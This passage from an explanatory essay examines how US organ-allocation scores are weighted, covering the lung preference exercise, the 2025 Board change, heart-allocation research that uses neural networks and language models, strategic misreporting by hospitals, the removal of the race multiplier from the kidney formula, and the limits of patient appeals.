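Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as survival, survival as twice as important as ease of delivery, and urgency as four times as important as ease of delivery. The weights are then in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method finds weights that approximately match all of them. In this method, unlike in the kidney surveys, people say directly how much each attribute should count.

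The exercise had 196 participants. Of these, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included recipients' relatives. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on it. The network recruited them through its website, its meetings and patient organisations, and Alcorn reminds the committee that this was not a public opinion survey.

The groups differed in ways that affect the average. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first. When participants weighed urgency against survival after transplant, the general public gave survival 64% and the hospital professionals gave it 44%. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

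The table compares the weights at each stage, in percent. The community column counts the six groups equally.

| Attribute | Old rules (estimated) | Community | Committee | Policy from 2023 | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Under 18 | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 | 18.9 |
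| Past organ donor | – | 11 | 4 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ease of delivery | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

Committee members reviewed the community's weights before repeating the exercise themselves, according to an October 2020 meeting summary (OPTN, 2020). A later presentation gives the committee's final answers (OPTN, 2021). Analysts then simulated four sets of weights. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mapped the trade-offs and found, for example, that raising the weight for being a child above 30% would not benefit children further. The committee then had six more sets simulated, one of which matches the 2023 policy. Miller and Alcorn report that deaths on the waiting list fell in all six simulations.

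The exercise seems to have most influenced the balance between urgency and survival. The old lung score gave urgency twice the weight of survival, whereas the community weighed them almost equally. According to OPTN's (2021) summary of the October 2021 meeting, when some commenters wanted to keep the old ratio, a committee member pointed to the community's answers. The policy gave urgency and survival 25% each.

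### Five points by emergency vote

In November 2025, the network's Board raised the weight on ease of delivery from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion, without asking people to compare the attributes again. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* explains that organisations had bypassed the ranked list more often since the new score began, and that the Board wanted to reduce this.

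The Board approved the change 30 to 2, according to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025). The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score, because bypassing was already becoming rarer and the change might have unintended effects. But it voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, to support this version if the Board decided it had to act. In the committee's simulations, weights above 15% were associated with more deaths on the waiting list. The change expires after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently.

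Five points can change who gets the lungs. Suppose candidate A is sicker than candidate B and rates 0.2 higher on urgency, while B lives closer and rates 0.45 higher on ease of delivery. Under the 2023 weights, A gains 5 points from urgency and B gains 4.5 from distance, so A ranks first. Under the revised weights, A gains about 4.7 and B gains 6.75. (The Board also changed the distance scale, which this example ignores.)

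The revised weights took effect in May 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that is campaigning to reverse them. In public comments that July, the University of Minnesota's lung programme warned of harm to patients who are already hard to match. LifeLink of Georgia, which recovers organs, asked the Board to explain why it departed from its committee's recommendation. The opponents could point to the exact numbers they wanted restored. They could not have done so if the ranking had come from an opaque model.

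The network planned similar scores for other organs. A July 2025 kidney committee summary (OPTN, 2025) listed continuous distribution for kidneys as paused, and in November the Board was still discussing what its lung decision meant for restarting such projects. The current kidney policy therefore does not come from an exercise like the one for lungs.

OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts* explains that the committee has chosen attributes for hearts and begun work on rating scales. In October 2026 the policy was still under consideration, and hearts still went to patients according to six levels of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a narrower reform that researchers have proposed, a score that estimates urgency from five laboratory results and four devices. The score is better than the six levels at identifying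 the patients most likely to die without a transplant, but it can't determine how much urgency should count relative to survival after the transplant.

### Asking about results instead of patients

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* starts from the objection that all these surveys ask people to design the means, by choosing which patient or attribute should have priority, when they may care mainly about the results. A person who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list can't easily work out how much weight to give urgency to achieve that.

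Participants in the study therefore compared results for the whole system. In one sample question, the second option offered 0.7 more years of life per donated heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the first. But each year it would also mean 95 fewer transplants within 12 months of listing and 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas. Participants could also answer that the options were too close to call.

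The researchers recruited from academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, more than half of them with doctorates, and another 22 gave up partway. Those who finished answered about 40 questions on average, which a program chose to narrow down each person's weights, and then ten more as a test. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the test answers, or 80% excluding those that were too close to call.

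Thirteen participants had also explained some of their answers in writing. The researchers gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, including GPT-6 Luna, to see whether the models could find something the weighted sum had missed. On these participants' 130 test questions, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time. The best language model was right 79.2% of the time, or on four fewer questions, when the models also received the fitted weights. Without the weights, the best scored 73.1%.

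On average, participants gave 37% of the weight to years of life gained, 28% to survival on the waiting list, and only 4% to distance. They disagreed a good deal about how much weight to give to whether a patient's biology makes them hard to match. The average was 10%, but the standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so the average describes few participants well.

The researchers then trained a neural network to make heart allocations that score well under the averaged weights. They trained it on records from January to March 2019 and tested it by simulating the rest of that year. The benchmark was a program that knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive. The network achieved 95% of the benchmark's utility, and the current policy achieved 66%.

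Most of that improvement did not require asking anyone about their values. A simple policy that always chose the patient with the most predicted years to gain scored 0.92. The network scored 0.03 higher, mainly by giving more hearts to disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients. The simulator also used predicted years of life to score the policies, so errors in those predictions could make both look better than they are. And the utility being maximised reflects the values of 26 people from academic communities, who can't be taken to represent patients or the public.

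Still, goals of this kind are easier to defend in public than a penalty for drinking. People who disagree about blame can agree that fewer patients should die waiting, and they can check each year whether fewer did. The method also lets people express concerns about the pattern of transplants. Flanigan and Si showed that comparisons of two patients can miss these concerns.

A patient who doesn't get a heart will want to know why the other patient did. The answer that the policy saves more years of life overall is relevant, but it would be the same for everyone on the list. The neural network adds a learned correction to each patient's predicted benefit, and no one can tell from this correction which goal ranked him below the other patient. The researchers point out that other optimisation methods could replace theirs, so a committee could use the same goals to set the weights of a readable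 points score. They did not test such a score, so it is unclear how much worse it would perform.

### Answering to one's own advantage

People with a stake in the policy may not answer honestly. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small rural hospital, which gains if organs travel further, and an urban one, which gains if they don't. Rural staff could understate the importance of distance, and urban staff could overstate it. Patients could also misstate the importance of attributes they have.

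Averaging rewards this kind of exaggeration. In the earlier example, if the two people who preferred B pretended to care only about waiting time, the averaged weights would be 0.3 for years of life and 0.7 for waiting, and B would get the kidney. In a vote between two patients, exaggerating would not help them, because a vote counts only which patient each person prefers. But real lists have many candidates, and Anagnostides and colleagues cite a theorem that any reasonable voting rule can then be manipulated.

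It is hard to tell from the answers whether anyone has done this. In a survey about hearts, past organ donors received a weight of 13.9%. That looks suspicious, since having donated doesn't make a heart patient sicker, but Anagnostides and colleagues note that rewarding donors could encourage donation. In the lung exercise, the staff who recover organs may have put past donors first out of gratitude, or because they see the shortage firsthand.

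Hospitals can also respond strategically to a policy. In 2018, the heart policy gave higher priority to patients with a certain balloon pump, and the share of transplant patients who had used one as a bridge rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. The pump can cause bleeding and other complications, so some patients may have taken on medical risk to move up the list. A kidney policy that counted past drinking would give patients a reason to lie to their doctors about it.

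Anagnostides and colleagues want designers to plan for such behaviour from the start. They recommend relying less on facts that hospitals can alter, auditing a random sample of cases, and asking people about goals and leaving the means to computers. The last recommendation would not stop a rural hospital from understating its aversion to long flights, since distance was one of the six results in the heart study. They also discuss clinicians' objection that a doctor who uses a pump to raise a patient's priority may be correcting a rule that underestimates how sick the patient is, and that a policy that prevents this could harm unusual patients.

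### A formula people could read and repair

The kidney allocation policy once included a race adjustment that counted against Black patients. Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys work from a waste product in the blood, and a widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start collecting waiting time once their estimate falls to 20. A non-Black patient with an estimate of 18 therefore qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex had an estimate of about 21 and did not.

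The network banned race-based formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to correct their waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which found that 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025.

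When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then declined slowly. Some other change in 2023 that mainly affected Black candidates could have caused the rise, but the timing and the lack of a similar rise among other candidates make the policy the most likely cause.

The repair was possible because the multiplier was written down, so critics could see what it did and argue that it was unjustified, and hospitals could recalculate old results without it. If a neural network had learned a similar penalty from postcodes, an audit might have revealed the gap between groups, but hospitals would have had no single number to remove and no simple way to work out how much waiting time to restore to each patient. The repair was still slow. The 2009 formula was public for 13 years before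 the transplant network banned it, too late for patients who had died waiting.

### What a refused patient can be told

The designs in this section would give the patient who used to drink different answers.

| How the hospital ranks patients | What it can tell him | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| A vote of individual models | How many people's models chose the other patient | The people surveyed, if they answered again |
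| A points score | How many points he lost for each attribute | His hospital, for a wrong fact; the policy's board, for a weight |
| A network trained to meet goals | What the goals are and how well the policy meets them | Whoever set the goals or trained the network |
| A random draw of one person's weights | Whose weights applied, and that another draw might have favoured him | Whoever chose to use a draw |

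The points score is the most useful to him because he can check each rating against his records and see whether correcting a mistake would have put him first. But the score doesn't include the reason for each weight.

Existing appeals mostly concern a patient's medical situation. According to OPTN's *Amend Status Extension Requirements in Adult Heart Allocation Policy*, a heart transplant programme can request an exception if it believes that a patient's risk of death and likely benefit match those of patients with a higher status. The programme makes the request on the patient's behalf, so a patient whose own doctors disagree with him may be unable to appeal. A Lung Review Board approves exceptions for lungs, and *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (Temple, 2024) includes a framework for a similar board for kidneys.

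He also has to know that something has happened. In September 2025, the kidney committee's agenda included a proposal to require hospitals to tell patients when their waiting-list status changes (OPTN, 2025). Federal officials have since opened an anonymous channel for patient safety complaints and launched a public dashboard on patients skipped contrary to policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement*.

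None of these routes is designed for the objection that a weight is unfair. A review board can decide that a patient is sicker than his score implies, but it doesn't change how everyone is scored. To change that, he would have to persuade the network's Board, as the lung patients are trying to do, and any change would probably come too late to get him the kidney he was refused.
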